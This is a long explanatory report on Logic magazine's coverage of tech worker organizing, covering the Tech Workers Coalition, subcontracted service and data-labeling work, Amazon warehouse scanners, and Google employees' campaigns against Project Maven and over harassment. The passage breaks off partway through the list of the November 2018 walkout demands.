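# Logic Magazine's coverage of tech labor and worker organizing

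## The magazine, its editors and the Tech Workers Coalition

Logic is a small American magazine about technology. Its first issue came out in San Francisco in early 2017, and it has been called Logic(s) since January 2023. Its recurring subjects include who works in the tech industry, why some of these workers began to organize in the years around 2016, and whether organizing gives them any say over what their employers build, including AI for the military. Its editors took part in the movement they wrote about. One had been involved since 2016 with the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC), a volunteer network that helps workers organize in and around the industry, and Logic's foundation later ran a school for tech workers.

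### How Logic began

Ben Tarnoff, Moira Weigel, Christa Hartsock and Jim Fingal founded the magazine, and all but Weigel had worked in or near tech. According to Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions about the Tech Industry* (2017), Tarnoff had moved to San Francisco for an engineering job, Fingal had joined a friend's music software company, and Hartsock was a developer fellow at the nonprofit Code for America. Weigel, who is married to Tarnoff, was finishing a doctorate in literature and media at Yale. The founders used their savings to print 500 copies of the first issue. More than 60 percent of the money went to writers, which Fingal called a political statement in itself.

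Accounts differ on whether Xiaowei Wang was a fifth founder. The newsletter 5it (2017) named four cofounders and credited Wang with creative direction. The Stanford Daily's *'Be shameless'* (2021) counted Wang, as art director, among the founders. Wang signed the first issue's editorial alongside the other four, and the magazine later called Wang a cofounder. The safest description is that Wang was involved from the start and ran the design.

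In their manifesto, Logic's *Disruption*, the magazine's founders called most tech writing "shallow and pointless" and blamed publicists who supplied anecdotes about company founders and overworked reporters who printed them. They promised to ask how the tools work, who pays for them, who builds them, and whom they enrich and impoverish. The manifesto was addressed to everyone who uses technology and did not single out workers. But a later mission statement, which appears in CLMP's *Logic Magazine*, a directory entry from an association of literary publishers, lists among its aims letting "rank-and-file tech workers", the people who build the products, speak for themselves.

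Donald Trump's election probably explains some of that shift, since it came after the founders had decided to start a magazine but before they had printed one. In *hello world*, the first issue's editorial, Fingal, Hartsock and colleagues wrote of Trump that "We have to fight him, and we will", announced a book on how to resist the new administration with technology, and told readers to expect the editors in the streets.

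### The Tech Workers Coalition

TWC is about three years older than the magazine. In *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)*, Tan and Redwine (2026) say it began in 2014 with conversations between Rachel Melendes and Matt Schaefer, a software engineer. Melendes had worked for a contractor in a tech company's cafeteria before becoming an organizer for Unite Here, a hospitality workers' union.

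The pair settled on two principles. The first was that "tech worker" should cover everyone whose labor keeps the industry running, including cafeteria staff and content moderators as well as programmers. The second was that a well-paid engineer is still a worker, whose interests conflict with management's. Tan and Redwine write that most people in the industry at the time would have found the phrase "tech worker" almost contradictory, and that the founders set out to popularize it for that reason, because anyone who adopted the name would also be adopting a view of their own class.

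Kristen Sheets, a longtime volunteer, told Tarnoff in early 2017 that the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) did not consider tech workers a special kind of worker, but thought their place in production gave them leverage they could use on behalf of others. From late 2016, TWC members put this into practice by helping unions recruit security guards and cafeteria workers on Silicon Valley campuses. Attendance at its meetings grew after the election, as employees who had watched their chief executives denounce Trump and then visit Trump Tower looked for something to do.

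On January 18, 2017, TWC led a protest at the Palo Alto headquarters of Palantir, a data analytics company whose cofounder Peter Thiel was advising Trump. Palantir's software already helped the government carry out workplace raids and deportations, and the protesters feared the company would also build the registry of Muslims that Trump had talked about. Tarnoff's Logic essay *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* puts the turnout at about seventy. BuzzFeed News' *Palantir Tried To Placate Protesters With Free Philz Coffee* reports "roughly 60", and The Christian Science Monitor's *Trump stirs apolitical Silicon Valley* reports more than 60.

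The demands concerned two government intelligence systems, AFI and FALCON, that Palantir had helped build. TWC wanted the company to disclose what it was doing to prevent abuse of the systems, and to dismantle the databases if it could not prevent it. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had already told Forbes that the company would refuse to build a registry if asked. On the day of the protest, Palantir set out free coffee. None of the protesters who spoke to BuzzFeed News expected the company to meet their demands.

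But Sophie Xie, a former Facebook designer who helped make the protest's website, said the point was to send a message to Palantir's employees, whom she called one of the most powerful levers for change inside the company. A pledge not to work for Palantir, which more than 75 people had signed by the night before the protest, was aimed at potential hires, since Stanford's computer science department was one of the firm's main sources of recruits. Melendes also attended, and Palo Alto Online, which identified her as a member of Unite Here, quoted her on the fear among hospitality workers.

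TWC has never legally been a union, and it does not negotiate contracts. Simone Robutti, an organizer in its Berlin and Italian chapters, said in Institute of Network Cultures' *The State of the Tech Workers Global Movement* that its job was to connect unions with tech workers when the two did not know how to talk to each other. Some chapters exclude managers who can fire people. Robutti said the organization tends to lose people when it succeeds, as when the London chapter became a union and some American volunteers left to build the Alphabet Workers Union at Google. He summarized this as "You win when you die". This may partly explain why the Bay Area chapter, by TWC's own account, had to restart in 2024 after a few years of low activity. The wider network is still active, and in 2026 its blog was promoting a weekend of protest against data centers.

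### Where the magazine and the movement overlap

The clearest tie between the magazine and the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) is Tarnoff's own involvement. In an endnote to his essay on the tech worker movement, written no earlier than March 2020, he discloses that he has been "involved with the organization since 2016", which was before Logic's first issue. He adds that TWC has no formal membership and does not say what he did there, so "involved" could mean anything from attending meetings to running them.

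*Tech Against Trump* (Tarnoff, Hartsock and Fingal, 2017), the book announced in the first editorial, came out in June 2017. It contains interviews with sixteen people who were opposing the administration from within tech or by using technology. Two of them were Schaefer and Sheets of TWC, and a third was David Huerta, who led the union that was organizing security guards with TWC's help. Tarnoff's interview with Schaefer and Sheets, *Trump's Tech Opposition*, also ran in the socialist magazine Jacobin, which introduced him only as a founding editor at Logic.

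The book's introduction is more telling than the guest list, because in it Logic's editors give their own views. They wrote that people in power have an interest in defining the tech worker narrowly, as a young Stanford graduate who codes long hours and asks few questions. The workers organizing against Trump, they wrote, included janitors, guards, cafeteria staff and shuttle drivers. They added that "meaningful change must come from below". This is TWC's first principle almost unchanged, and the editors present it as their own view of the industry.

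TWC's Berlin chapter has a looser connection to the magazine. Robutti recalls going to a talk in about early 2019 where Tarnoff discussed the American movement and presented a new issue of Logic. At the end, another audience member, Yonatan Miller, stood up and shouted, "Who wants to start a chapter in Berlin?" Robutti joined and set up a study group. The chapter did begin at a Logic event, but Miller proposed it, and nothing in Robutti's account suggests that Tarnoff had planned it. The episode does show that some of the magazine's readers were also potential recruits for TWC.

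Tarnoff also helps run Collective Action in Tech, a volunteer project that catalogs workers' protests across the industry. JS Tan started it in 2018 while organizing at Microsoft, and from the beginning included Uber drivers and warehouse staff alongside office workers. Jacobin's *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power* (2021) reports that the project documented more than a hundred workplace actions in 2020. Collective Action in Tech's *About Us* page lists Tarnoff, Tan and Redwine among the seven people who maintain the project, and says it aims both to record what workers do and to help them "theorize the tech workers movement together."

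Because of that overlap, a claim about TWC can appear in three or four places and still come from one small circle of people who knew each other. Tarnoff's essay uses the project's data to show that protests rose sharply in 2018, and it is unclear whether he was already helping to run the project when he wrote it. The Nation's *Move Fast and Build Solidarity* takes its story of TWC's founding from a report that Weigel wrote for the Guardian. Tan and Redwine, who are TWC members and Tarnoff's colleagues, rely on the same report for their account of a union drive in Facebook's cafeterias. Where outside reporters were present, as at Palantir, their accounts roughly match Tarnoff's, which is some reassurance.

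### A school for tech workers

Logic School, later called Collective Action School, was a free online course. Collective Action School's *Remake tech from below* invited applications from any tech worker, "whether you're a project manager, warehouse worker, software engineer, or ride share driver". Full-time students could not apply. The 2023 course ran for thirteen weeks, with a two-hour live session and about three hours of reading and project work each week. The Processing Foundation and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, supported it.

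Participants could learn to organize a workplace, contribute to a data visualization project or a worker-owned platform, or build something new. Guest lecturers included the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna, and Redwine, who had helped organize the union at Kickstarter. The school called its theory of change "grassroots", meaning that the people who make the industry run have the power to transform it and to imagine and build different technologies. This is a stronger claim than TWC's argument about leverage, because workers would design an alternative as well as restrain their employers.

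Wang's student project, *Beyond the Default*, tested the claim by interviewing "N", a Google engineer who had helped start the Alphabet Workers Union. N thought that a union should ideally control what the company does, on behalf of everyone its products affect. But a union needs a strong majority before it can try, and N's had perhaps one or two thousand members among tens of thousands of employees. Recruiting the rest meant winning over people with no commitment to unions, which could mean keeping quiet on political questions for a while. N also described a campaign over pay for remote staff in which Google gave in completely, but N declined to call it a victory because it mostly made rich people richer.

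### Whether Logic had a line

"I don't think of us as an activist publication with a line we're pushing", Weigel told the journalist Sarah Leonard in an interview published as *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement*. She said the editors and contributors shared "a common set of questions", and that the readers they had in mind were academics, activists, rank-and-file tech workers, journalists and artists. The Stanford Daily got a similar impression from a panel with the four founders, writing that they wanted to ask questions rather than advance a worldview.

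This is believable for the magazine as a whole. The issue that Weigel and Tarnoff were promoting at the time contained a long proposal for planning an economy without markets and an interview with an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, and it would be hard to derive both from one program. There is no sign that TWC ever had a say in what Logic printed. The two are connected through individuals, mainly Tarnoff. The school also published N's doubts, so it is not suppressing bad news.

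The editors did, however, have a position on labor. By mid-2017 they had stated that tech workers include the people who clean the offices, and that change will come from them and their colleagues, not from executives. Their successors at the magazine also saw a shared politics, crediting the founders with "a commitment to an anti-capitalist framework". Weigel's denial is best read as a statement about editorial control, and in that sense it is probably true, but it does not make Logic a neutral observer of the organizing it covered. The editors' closeness to organizers got them candid interviews, but it also gave them a stake in whether a campaign had worked.

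### From Logic to Logic(s)

The founders gave up the magazine after eighteen issues. In *Logic(s)*, Abdurahman and Wang (2022) announced that they would take over the leadership in January 2023, with J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who directed a project called We Be Imagining, as editor in chief and Wang as creative director. They gave mostly material reasons for the change. The core team was largely unpaid, and burnout was a constant worry. Subscriptions were the magazine's only income and left too little to develop the poor and marginalized writers they wanted to publish. They also thought that the founders had in many ways achieved their original aim of deepening the conversation about technology, and that a magazine has to outgrow the moment that produced it.

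They described the new version as the first queer Black and Asian tech magazine, with more poetry, art and fiction and more attention to Asia and Africa. They wanted stories about automated systems in public services, such as software that decides who is eligible for Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes. None of the story ideas they listed was about workplace organizing. Logic did not drop labor immediately, since the school's 2023 course began after the handover, but most of the coverage that made the magazine part of the tech worker movement appeared under the founders.

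The magazine gained funding with the change. Incite, an institute at Columbia University, agreed to provide administrative and other support for three years, and its *Logic(s) Magazine* page lists the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network as funders. Logic(s) (2024) reported that by March 2024 a typical issue had grown from about eleven black-and-white articles to twenty-five pieces in color, and that more than twenty-five people had joined the staff that year as editors, fact-checkers and fellows.

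Incite's project page lists its support for Logic(s) as ending in 2025, and the most recent issue it lists is "Out of Place", from December 2024. The page may be out of date, so it is unclear whether Logic(s) published anything in 2025 or 2026.

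## Contract workers and the claim that engineers are workers too

Logic's fullest argument about class is Tarnoff's essay *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*. He probably finished it in spring 2020, since it dates from March of that year at the earliest and never mentions the pandemic. Writing for socialists, he wanted to explain why some software engineers had started calling themselves workers, even though they earn far more than most people and had long thought of themselves as professionals or entrepreneurs. He argues that they learned to do so partly from the cooks, guards and janitors on their own campuses.

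The movement Tarnoff describes had varied demands. Some workers wanted better pay and conditions, some wanted workplaces free of harassment and racism, as in the Google walkout of November 2018, and others objected to what their company sold and to whom. Tarnoff also divides the workers by employer and type of job. Subcontracted service workers cook, clean, guard and drive for a tech company, but another firm pays them. Subcontracted office workers are also paid by another firm, and they do desk work such as labeling data, moderating content or writing software. Full-time office workers work directly for the tech company. He regards this as a hierarchy with the service workers at the bottom, and says the movement started with them.

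### How the cafeteria drives reached the engineers

Silicon Valley's employers worked hard to keep unions out. Robert Noyce, a cofounder of Intel, said in 1963 that staying non-union was "essential for survival" for most of the region's companies. The staff cafeteria began as an anti-union measure at the microwave tube firms of the 1930s and 1940s. Tarnoff writes that service workers broke through when the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) targeted the famous companies where janitors worked rather than the obscure firms that paid them. SEIU members protested at Apple's shareholder meetings, boycotted its products and held a hunger strike outside its offices. In 1992, after a year and a half of campaigning, more than 130 janitors at an Apple subcontractor signed their first union contract.

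The later wave was much larger, with five thousand subcontracted service workers in Silicon Valley unionizing between 2014 and 2017. Tarnoff attributes this mainly to the cost of living. A 2016 study found that these workers made about $20,000 a year on average, less than the median annual rent in Santa Clara County. At Facebook, full-time employees with ties to TWC handed out union literature to the cafeteria staff, signed union organizers onto the campus as guests, and joined visits to workers' homes. In July 2017, more than 500 Facebook food workers voted to join Unite Here.

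One Facebook employee who helped with the campaign told Tarnoff that he had absorbed a dislike of unions from the investor Paul Graham and others, and that the campaign made him realize that "a union is just a group of workers making demands together". He also learned methods that he used in later campaigns, such as how to find leverage points and measure a campaign's coverage of a workplace. Stephanie Parker, an organizer of the Google walkout, told Wired that watching cafeteria workers and guards demand benefits and respect had helped her see parallels with her own experience as a Black woman in tech. Tarnoff concludes that contact with service workers made engineers notice things about their own jobs that they had been able to ignore.

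Tarnoff's account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The employees who signed union organizers into Facebook already had ties to TWC, which taught that engineers are workers, so some of them probably believed this before they met the cafeteria staff. Tarnoff quotes one person whose view of unions changed during the campaign, but he does not say how many employees helped, and he quotes nobody who helped and whose view stayed the same. The order of events fits his account, since the service workers' drives came before the surge of protest among office workers in 2018. But he gives two other causes for that surge, Trump's election and the clashes with management that followed, and his evidence does not separate their effects from those of the cafeteria campaigns.

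### A janitor, a support agent and an engineer

The number of supervisors, technicians and professionals grew under capitalism, although Marx had expected it to sort nearly everyone into owners and workers. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright called their jobs "contradictory class locations" because the jobs share features with both classes. Tarnoff applies the idea by treating "I am a worker" as a hypothesis that people check against their jobs.

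A janitor who cleans Google's offices for a subcontractor will find plenty of evidence that they are a worker. A subcontracted customer support agent has a desk job, which makes the case slightly less clear, but the description still fits easily because the pay is fairly low, the job is insecure and the agent has hardly any autonomy. A staff engineer can find evidence for and against. Engineers have good salaries, some freedom in how they work and sometimes a meaningful stake in the company, but they have no say in what it invests in or builds. Tarnoff thinks they felt this exclusion more sharply after the 2016 election, when many feared that their employers would build a registry of Muslims.

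Wright had argued in 1976 that economics does not settle the class of such people, so politics and ideas can. Tarnoff thinks Wright may have overstated this, because people have to find a description of their job believable while they are doing it. The correction is sensible, but engineers' jobs offer evidence for either answer, so the theory would fit just as well if they had kept thinking of themselves as future founders. It is more informative about change over time. If companies outsource or automate more office work, more engineers should find the worker label convincing.

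Whether engineers are workers is clearer in law. Engineers at Lanetix, a logistics software company, had the same right to organize as cafeteria workers, whatever they thought about their class. In January 2018 the company fired fifteen of them after they announced plans to unionize. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections, issued a complaint alleging numerous violations of labor law, and the engineers received a settlement of $775,000.

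Race and gender play a large part in Tarnoff's account. Following the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, he treats them as ways people live their class. Women and people of color are less common among full-time office workers and earn less on average. He argues that this makes them more likely to doubt that management is on their side and to see what they have in common with subcontracted staff. Parker is his main example. The group Working Partnerships USA estimated in 2016 that Black or Latinx workers made up 10 percent of Silicon Valley's direct workforce, 26 percent of its white-collar contract workforce and 58 percent of its blue-collar contract workforce.

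Tarnoff adds that most of the movement's leaders have been women and people of color, but he gives no count. This may partly be simply because the movement's biggest protest was about sexual harassment and discrimination, and the people with the most cause to complain were likely to lead it.

### Contract work inside the office

In March 2019 the New York Times reported, citing an internal document, that Google had 121,000 temps, vendors and contractors and 102,000 full-time employees. Some of the contractors did the same work as the employees beside them for less money. Tarnoff thinks that an engineer might feel solidarity with a janitor, but that a contract programmer showed engineers what their own jobs could become. When Meredith Whittaker, a leading organizer at Google, left in the summer of 2019, she wrote that everyone there except upper management would soon be a subcontracted worker.

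That spring Google had shortened the contracts of thirty-four temps who helped write the "personality" of Google Assistant. More than 900 Google workers signed a letter in response. Google then promised minimum standards for its contract workers in the United States. The firms that supplied them would have to offer anyone working at least 33 hours a week a wage of $15 an hour, comprehensive health insurance, at least eight paid sick days, twelve weeks of paid parental leave and $5,000 a year for tuition. Tarnoff does not report that the thirty-four got their original contracts back. Facebook made similar concessions after its own contractors and full-time staff organized together. In May 2019 it announced a higher minimum wage for contract workers and said vendors would have to provide content moderators with on-site counseling during all working hours.

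In September 2019, data analysts at a Google contractor in Pittsburgh voted to join the United Steelworkers. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) identifies the firm as HCL America and calls the analysts' union the first American tech union to win recognition through the NLRB. Tarnoff writes that Pittsburgh and Kickstarter, where full-time staff voted to unionize in February 2020, would have the country's first white-collar tech unions. An earlier case in one of his endnotes makes this doubtful. In 2014, 38 bug testers who worked in Microsoft's offices for a temp agency called Lionbridge voted to unionize. Lionbridge fired them two years later.

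The Lionbridge case shows how insecure such gains are. A union vote obliges an employer to bargain, but it does not guarantee a contract or that the jobs will last. Google's minimum standards were company policy rather than part of a union contract, so Google could withdraw them. Tarnoff's essay ends too early to show whether the suppliers complied. By the end of 2019, Google had also fired five employees involved in organizing.

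Contractors might not have been much better off even if their suppliers had met the standards. A single parent contracting for a large tech company told Sum and colleagues that they could not live on $19 an hour, which is $4 more than the minimum Google had promised. Another contractor said they earned a third as much as the person sitting opposite them, who worked on the same project. Sum and colleagues withhold the employers' names to protect the people they interviewed, so neither account is evidence about Google in particular.

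### The labor the essay leaves out

Tarnoff ends by saying that the movement must take its direction from "the Google security guard, the Uber driver, the Amazon warehouse worker". He admits that his essay leaves out two of those three. Logic covered the warehouses in a separate report by Sam Adler-Bell. In a passage reprinted in e-flux Conversations' *Worker Resistance on Amazon Warehouses*, Adler-Bell says he talked to current and former employees and to organizers, and read exit interviews and the online forums where Amazon's workers trade advice.

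Adler-Bell explained how the company's handheld scanner sets the pace. It shows where the next item is and counts down the time a worker should take to reach it. If the worker is late, it counts up the time the worker has to make up. It also records "time off task", the gaps between scans, and more than fifteen minutes of this leads to a visit from a manager or a written warning. Managers post a daily ranking of everyone's productivity. Some workers raise their count by scanning several bins of small items in quick succession, and one left a count loaded in his scanner over a break so that he appeared to restart with a burst of work. Adler-Bell compared these tricks to what the scholar James C. Scott, writing about Malaysian peasants in 1985, called "weapons of the weak", such as foot-dragging and pilfering by people who cannot safely confront those in charge.

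Later reporting supports Adler-Bell on the scanners. According to documents described in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*, Amazon used the scanner data to identify workers "automatically" for termination. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, reported that British warehouse staff still worked to a target set by an algorithm. In UIC Center for Urban Economic Development's *Pain Points* (2023), a survey of 1,484 workers at 451 American facilities, 41 percent said they had been injured in an Amazon warehouse, and 69 percent had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. In Jacobin's *Amazon Workers Are Confronting Automation-Driven Speedup* (2025), a worker reports that as robots arrive at delivery stations, fewer people are employed and those who stay have to work faster.

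Engineers at Amazon wrote this software, which complicates the claim that they and the warehouse staff are on the same side. Tarnoff addresses this problem only in an endnote. He cites Barbara and John Ehrenreich, who argued in 1977 that professionals and managers have "an objectively antagonistic relationship to the working class" because their job is to manage it. He concedes that this is often true in tech and gives the example of an Uber engineer who builds the systems that discipline drivers.

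The objection deserves more discussion. An engineer and a driver may both lack a say in company strategy, but the engineer may write the rules the driver has to obey. In Tarnoff's favor, office staff traveled from Seattle to Minnesota in July 2019 to support a one-day strike at an Amazon warehouse, carrying hundreds of messages of solidarity from coworkers. But the travelers were already active in Amazon's climate campaign, and sending a message of solidarity is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work on the scanner.

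Data labelers, who tag the images and text from which AI systems learn, pose the further difficulty of distance, since many live in low-wage countries. Logic's issue 15, published in December 2021, carried "Family Units," an essay by the researcher Julian Posada on labelers in Venezuela. The issue's editorial, *A Body of Work That Cannot Be Ignored* (Abdurahman, 2021), described the work as tedious, badly paid and hidden behind promises of automation. *Family Units*, a short post by jboy with the same title as the essay, quotes Posada's argument that Venezuela's economic crisis, the pandemic and remote schooling had all benefited the labeling platforms and their investors. The platforms suddenly had some of the cheapest labor anywhere. The Pulitzer Center published reporting on well-educated Venezuelans who took up the work to survive and then saw companies cut their pay or suspend their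 accounts.

Posada also interviewed 38 Latin American platform workers for *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* (2022) and concluded that they worked in a market almost free of outside constraint, because so little regulation covers data production. Tarnoff's measure of a worker is a lack of control over what the company builds, and by that measure labelers are workers in a stronger sense than any engineer. One data worker told Sum and colleagues about being horrified to realize that data they had labeled might have been used to train AI weapons without anyone asking for their consent.

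Yet the process that Tarnoff describes at Facebook could hardly take place between engineers in California and labelers in Venezuela, because it depended on engineers and service workers meeting in the same buildings. If solidarity needs that kind of contact, it will be weakest toward labelers, on whom AI companies increasingly rely.

Logic(s) does not seem to have published much on data workers after Posada's essay. Its first issue under the new name, *supa dupa skies (move slow and heal things)*, came out in May 2023 and included a report by Agnee Ghosh on gig workers in India who face caste oppression and algorithmic pay discrimination. It also had an essay by Whittaker that traced Charles Babbage's ideas about controlling workers, which he built into his calculating engines, to plantation management. The issue had no article on data labeling. Issue 20, at the end of that year, included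 essays on software for screening families and on electronic medical records, but apparently none on data labelers.

Data labelers have meanwhile begun to organize without waiting for engineers. In Kenya, Joan Kinyua, Michael Geoffrey Asia and Ephantus Kanyugi founded the Data Labellers Association. BehanBox's *data work under big tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026), an interview with Kinyua and Asia, covers trauma and the difficulty of unionizing in Kenya, among other subjects. Kinyua told the AI Now Institute about a wider African Tech Workers Movement of data labelers, content moderators, Uber drivers and delivery workers, who joined forces because they shared problems. This is close to TWC's broad idea of the tech worker, though her list includes no software engineers.

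### What forty-four organizers said

Sum and colleagues come closest to testing Tarnoff's account, though their test is not independent. They interviewed 44 organizers at 28 American workplaces, for about ninety minutes each, and looked for common themes in the transcripts. They found some of the organizers through TWC's Slack channel. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the team thanks Collective Action in Tech for its support.

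Most of the people interviewed were full-time employees of tech companies, and none worked for the food, cleaning or transport firms that serve those companies. The interviews and Tarnoff's essay both rely on people who had already chosen to organize, so neither can show how typical those people are. Tarnoff and Aaron Petcoff acknowledged in Jacobin that many well-paid tech workers identify with management.

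Many of the organizers had come to see themselves as workers, usually because of something their own employer had done, such as laying people off or firing a colleague who spoke up. No engineer quoted in the study credits a cafeteria campaign for the change. This fits what Tarnoff's theory implies about outsourcing and insecurity better than it fits his history of how the movement began. Some engineers did organize on behalf of colleagues in worse jobs. A logistics worker welcomed the support of office staff but did not identify as a "tech worker", and a former union organizer wondered what solidarity could mean between people whose conditions differ so much.

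Remote work has also made the kind of contact Tarnoff describes rarer within the United States. Organizers missed the casual conversations of an office, and one said that people are less willing to strike alongside colleagues they never see. Coworkers abroad are even harder to include because American law excludes them from the bargaining unit, the group a union represents. In one campaign that the union lost, management used this exclusion to portray the union as hostile to foreign staff.

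Tarnoff called the militancy of a software engineer "a fragile thing" and blamed the contradictions of the engineer's class position. The interviews by Sum and colleagues suggest a second reason. In Tarnoff's account, engineers could put pressure on management because they were expensive to replace and could easily find another job. Several interviewees, including engineers, were unemployed, some for well over a year. So the layoffs that persuade engineers they are workers also take away much of the leverage that made their protests effective. After a round of layoffs at one company, management offered every remaining employee money to leave. Most accepted, including the last of the organizers, and the union dissolved. Many later questioned the decision because they were still unemployed or could not find another job that paid as well.

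## Project Maven, the Google walkout and workers' power over what is built

Tarnoff's main evidence that engineers can influence what their employers build is the 2018 campaign by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to analyze drone footage. That June, Google announced that it would not renew its contract. Tarnoff treats this as the moment the tech worker movement arrived. Many people in the industry had wanted to refuse work they thought was wrong since Trump's election, and he thinks they learned how from the Maven campaign.

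### From a pledge to a campaign

An earlier attempt, the Never Again pledge, went online on December 13, 2016, the day before tech executives met Trump at Trump Tower. Signatories promised not to build a database identifying people by race, religion or national origin. The name referred to IBM, whose punch-card machines had helped the Nazis carry out the Holocaust. The pledge drew 1,300 signatures in two days and nearly 3,000 by the time its organizers closed it after eight days.

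It was less clear how the signatories would keep their promise. The options in the pledge ranged from destroying data to whistleblowing and resigning, most of which a person could do alone. The registry of Muslims was never created, so no signatory had to choose between these options.

On January 30, 2017, more than two thousand Google employees in eight offices walked out over Trump's ban on entry from seven Muslim-majority countries. Management supported the protest, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its cofounder Sergey Brin both spoke at it. The company had already backed a legal challenge to the ban. The employees demanded nothing from Google, so the walkout is little evidence of their power over it. Tarnoff concludes only that they could organize a large protest very quickly.

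### How employees fought Maven

Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017 and tried to keep it quiet. The fullest account of what followed is in *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, Tarnoff's interview with an organizer he calls Kim. Jacobin published the interview in June 2018, and Logic does not seem to have printed anything of its own about Maven in 2018 or 2019. Tarnoff's later essay for Logic quotes an unnamed "anti-Maven organizer" whose words match Kim's, so both of his accounts rely heavily on one participant.

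Kim told Tarnoff that the objectors came from several parts of the company, including its cloud business and the AI lab DeepMind. They first complained to human resources, the ethics compliance team and Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. When that failed, they described the project on Google's internal social network, and in February 2018 they circulated a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract. About a hundred people signed on the first night, and a thousand had signed in less than a day.

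At a company meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had beyond the question session. Brin answered that being able to ask the question was her voice, and that few companies would allow it. Kim thought he was right about other companies, but the remark struck almost everyone as out of touch. Another five or six hundred people signed that day.

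The campaign then split into small groups that mostly ran themselves. One tracked resignations, another got questions about Maven onto the agenda of every company meeting, and another made jokes about it on Memegen, Google's internal meme site. Kim says managers began using the memes to gauge discontent. In April the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) started a petition for workers at other companies, and in May a group of academics published a letter of support. Its signatories included Terry Winograd, the former doctoral adviser of Google co-founder Larry Page.

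Managers responded with three two-hour meetings, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. They had told staff that Maven was a one-off $9 million contract for non-offensive purposes. Kim says the company privately expected it to grow to $250 million a year. In April Defense One reported, citing conversations with Pentagon officials, that Maven was a pilot for further work with the military. Kim believed Google was using Maven to prove itself for a $10 billion military cloud contract. Kim also thought that losing employees' trust hurt management as much as anything the organizers did.

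On June 1, Greene announced that Google would not seek another Maven contract. The decision surprised the organizers, but it was less than they had asked for. According to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, the signatories wanted Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Google instead let the existing contract, which Kim expected could last until March 2019, run and published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. Tarnoff's essay sometimes overstates the decision by calling it a cancellation.

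Sources differ on how many people took part. Tarnoff's introduction to the interview gives nearly five thousand signatures and "dozens" of resignations. In mid-May 2018, Gizmodo reported nearly four thousand signatures and about a dozen resignations. The signature counts are compatible because people were still signing, and the final number was probably between four and five thousand. About a dozen is the safer figure for resignations, since Tarnoff does not give a source for "dozens". Even five thousand signatures would be about 5 percent of the 102,000 employees Google had in March 2019.

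### Why Google might have given in

Tarnoff argues that 5 percent of the staff could change the company's decision without stopping work because engineers are expensive to hire and train and can usually find another job. If many are visibly unhappy, management has to worry that some will leave, others will lose interest in their work, and good candidates will go elsewhere. Employees can therefore threaten profits just by making their discontent known, as long as they are organized enough that managers cannot dismiss it as a few complaints.

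He gives two reasons why this happened at Google first. Employees who objected could find each other through the company's mailing lists, social network and meme site, and the company had a tradition of open argument about its decisions. Employees also took the old slogan "Don't be evil" seriously and expected executives to put ethics before profit, so a secret military contract felt like a betrayal.

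Trust had already fallen in 2017, after the engineer James Damore circulated a memo attacking Google's diversity efforts. Right-wing colleagues leaked their opponents' posts to sites such as Breitbart, and online harassment followed. Tarnoff says management failed to protect the people targeted. One of them, Liz Fong-Jones, brought in a labor group to explain employees' legal right to organize.

The argument is reasonable, but Tarnoff has no figures on hiring or retention, and a dozen resignations could not have hurt a company of Google's size. The best sign that managers were worried about morale is their interest in the memes. But they also faced months of bad press and a public rebuke from well-known computer scientists, and Tarnoff doesn't separate the effects of these pressures. Google also had little money to lose by giving up the contract if it really was worth only $9 million at that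 point.

Tarnoff leaves out an episode that gives more direct evidence of engineers' power. According to Notes from Below's *Looking Back*, key engineers at Google refused in early 2018 to build an "air gap", a security feature the company needed before it could take on classified military projects, and their boycott stopped the work. This was much closer to a strike than the Maven letter was, and it depended on a few people whom Google could not easily replace on that job.

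### Letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce

Kim answered the objection that someone else would build whatever Google refused to. When workers at one company refuse, Kim said, they encourage workers elsewhere to refuse too. A week after Google's announcement, the Tech Workers Coalition newsletter *Issue 3* (2018) recommended the interview to readers as workers elsewhere began "to take up the mantle".

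Workers at other companies also protested. Less than three weeks after Google's announcement, Microsoft employees posted a letter asking the company to stop providing cloud services to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under a $19.4 million deal. Two days later, the press reported that Amazon workers had signed a letter asking the company to end its work with ICE and stop selling facial recognition to the police. Within the week, the press also reported a letter from Salesforce workers about the company's contract with Customs and Border Protection. Organizers used the name #TechWontBuildIt for these campaigns. In November 2018, hundreds of Google employees also signed a letter against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, which Google later dropped.

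Kim was right that protest would spread. Employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote letters too, but Tarnoff does not report that any of these companies gave up the contracts. If he is right about Google's culture, this difference is to be expected, because the other companies' employees had the same skills but not the same tradition of arguing with management.

### The walkout of November 1, 2018

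The largest protest of the period was over Google's handling of sexual harassment. On October 25, 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after management found an allegation of sexual harassment against him credible. Seven days later, more than twenty thousand employees and contractors walked out in fifty cities. The walkout began in Tokyo, where a hundred people left the office at 11:10 in the morning (Kowitt 2019, *Inside Google's Civil War*). Many of its leaders had also organized against Maven and Dragonfly.

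The 20,000 people who joined the walkout were roughly 9 percent of the 223,000 employees and contractors Google had in March 2019. The share is approximate because the headcount dates from four months after the walkout, but it is high for a protest organized in a week.

The organizers had five demands:

- an end to forced arbitration in harassment and discrimination cases, meaning the rule that employees take such complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court
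- a commitment to end inequality in pay and opportunity
- a public report on sexual harassment
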